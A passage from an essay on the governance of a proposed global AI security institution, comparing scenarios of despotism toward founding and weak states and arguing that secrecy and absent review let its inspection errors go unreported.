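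| Event | Despotic towards everyone | Weak because its founders want it weak | Despotic only towards weak states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founding power refuses an inspection | The institution gets in or punishes it | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| A small country refuses an inspection | The institution gets in or punishes it | Little happens | The institution gets in or punishes it |
| The institution asks for its own inspectors and satellites | It already has them, or can insist | The founders refuse | The founders agree but decide where it may use them |
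| A founding power stops paying | Work continues | Work slows, and the founder doesn't mind | Work continues where the remaining founders want it |

If the institution punished ten small countries and no large ones, that count alone would not show bias, because the small countries might have broken the rules more often. Choosing inspection sites at random would help, because researchers could then compare how the institution responded when different countries refused the same kind of request. This comparison could still mislead if small countries were too frightened to refuse anything. If no country refused, the reason could be trust or despotism, and a government's private complaints might be better evidence than its votes.

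Some of the evidence would be available early. The risk of general despotism would be higher if the institution controlled chip switches or weapons from the start, or if its director could hire staff and raise money without the founders' help. If it relied on the founders for all of these, the other outcomes would be more likely. Observers would probably learn more from the first request to inspect a founder's own data centre than from several years of routine visits elsewhere.

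### Mistakes that nobody reports

A global AI security institution that escapes criticism may be worse at preventing disasters, which matters even to people who would accept some loss of liberty in exchange for safety. During the Great Leap Forward, officials who reported that the policy was failing risked their lives. An AI inspectorate would be unlikely to kill its critics, but an inspector who could lose a career for admitting an error would still have a good reason to hide it.

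The sanctions list shows another way mistakes can survive. If a committee names the wrong person and never reveals its evidence, the person most likely to spot the mistake cannot correct it. The right to be heard is usually defended on grounds of fairness, but it is also an easy way to find errors. The UN's refusal to compensate victims in Kosovo may have had a similar effect, since people have less reason to bring complaints if they won't be compensated. There is little direct evidence on how many errors went unreported in either case, so this argument rests more on incentives than on findings.

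AI could make such errors larger. Bullock and colleagues point out that if many agencies use the same AI model, it can make harmful decisions on a large scale before anybody notices. Likewise, if a single global institution's monitoring system could not recognise a new kind of chip cluster, it might miss every such cluster in the world. Several national inspectorates with different systems would be less likely to share a blind spot. Bostrom warns more broadly that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, people might never get the chance to show that another way worked better.

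An institution may also find a problem and fail to deal with it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used software to identify fake firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for what to do next. A parliament or newspaper could at least have asked why, whereas an institution that worked in secret would have to notice its own inaction.

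The institution would also need information from people it did not employ. An engineer may know about a dangerous project long before an inspector does, and Bostrom himself recommends better systems for whistleblowers. Engineers who expected the institution to protect them would be more likely to come forward than those who feared it. Companies and governments that feared arbitrary punishment would hide more, including harmless work that they thought someone might misunderstand.

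A defender of the unchecked institution could reply that good enough surveillance makes voluntary reports unnecessary. In Bostrom's Panopticon, for example, the authorities see everything people type. The reply may be right for a system that watches everybody all the time, but it means accepting the most oppressive version of the institution to replace information that people withhold because of oppression. A body that watched only chips and data centres would still depend on people to tell it what the chips were being used for.

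The stronger reply is that outside review takes time, critics are sometimes wrong, and a public argument about an inspection could warn the people under suspicion. These are reasons to delay the review, but they don't justify abolishing it. Founders could also measure how often the institution fails by having an independent team set up harmless decoy projects and record how many the inspectors find. The team would have to report to someone other than the director, who could otherwise hide a bad result.
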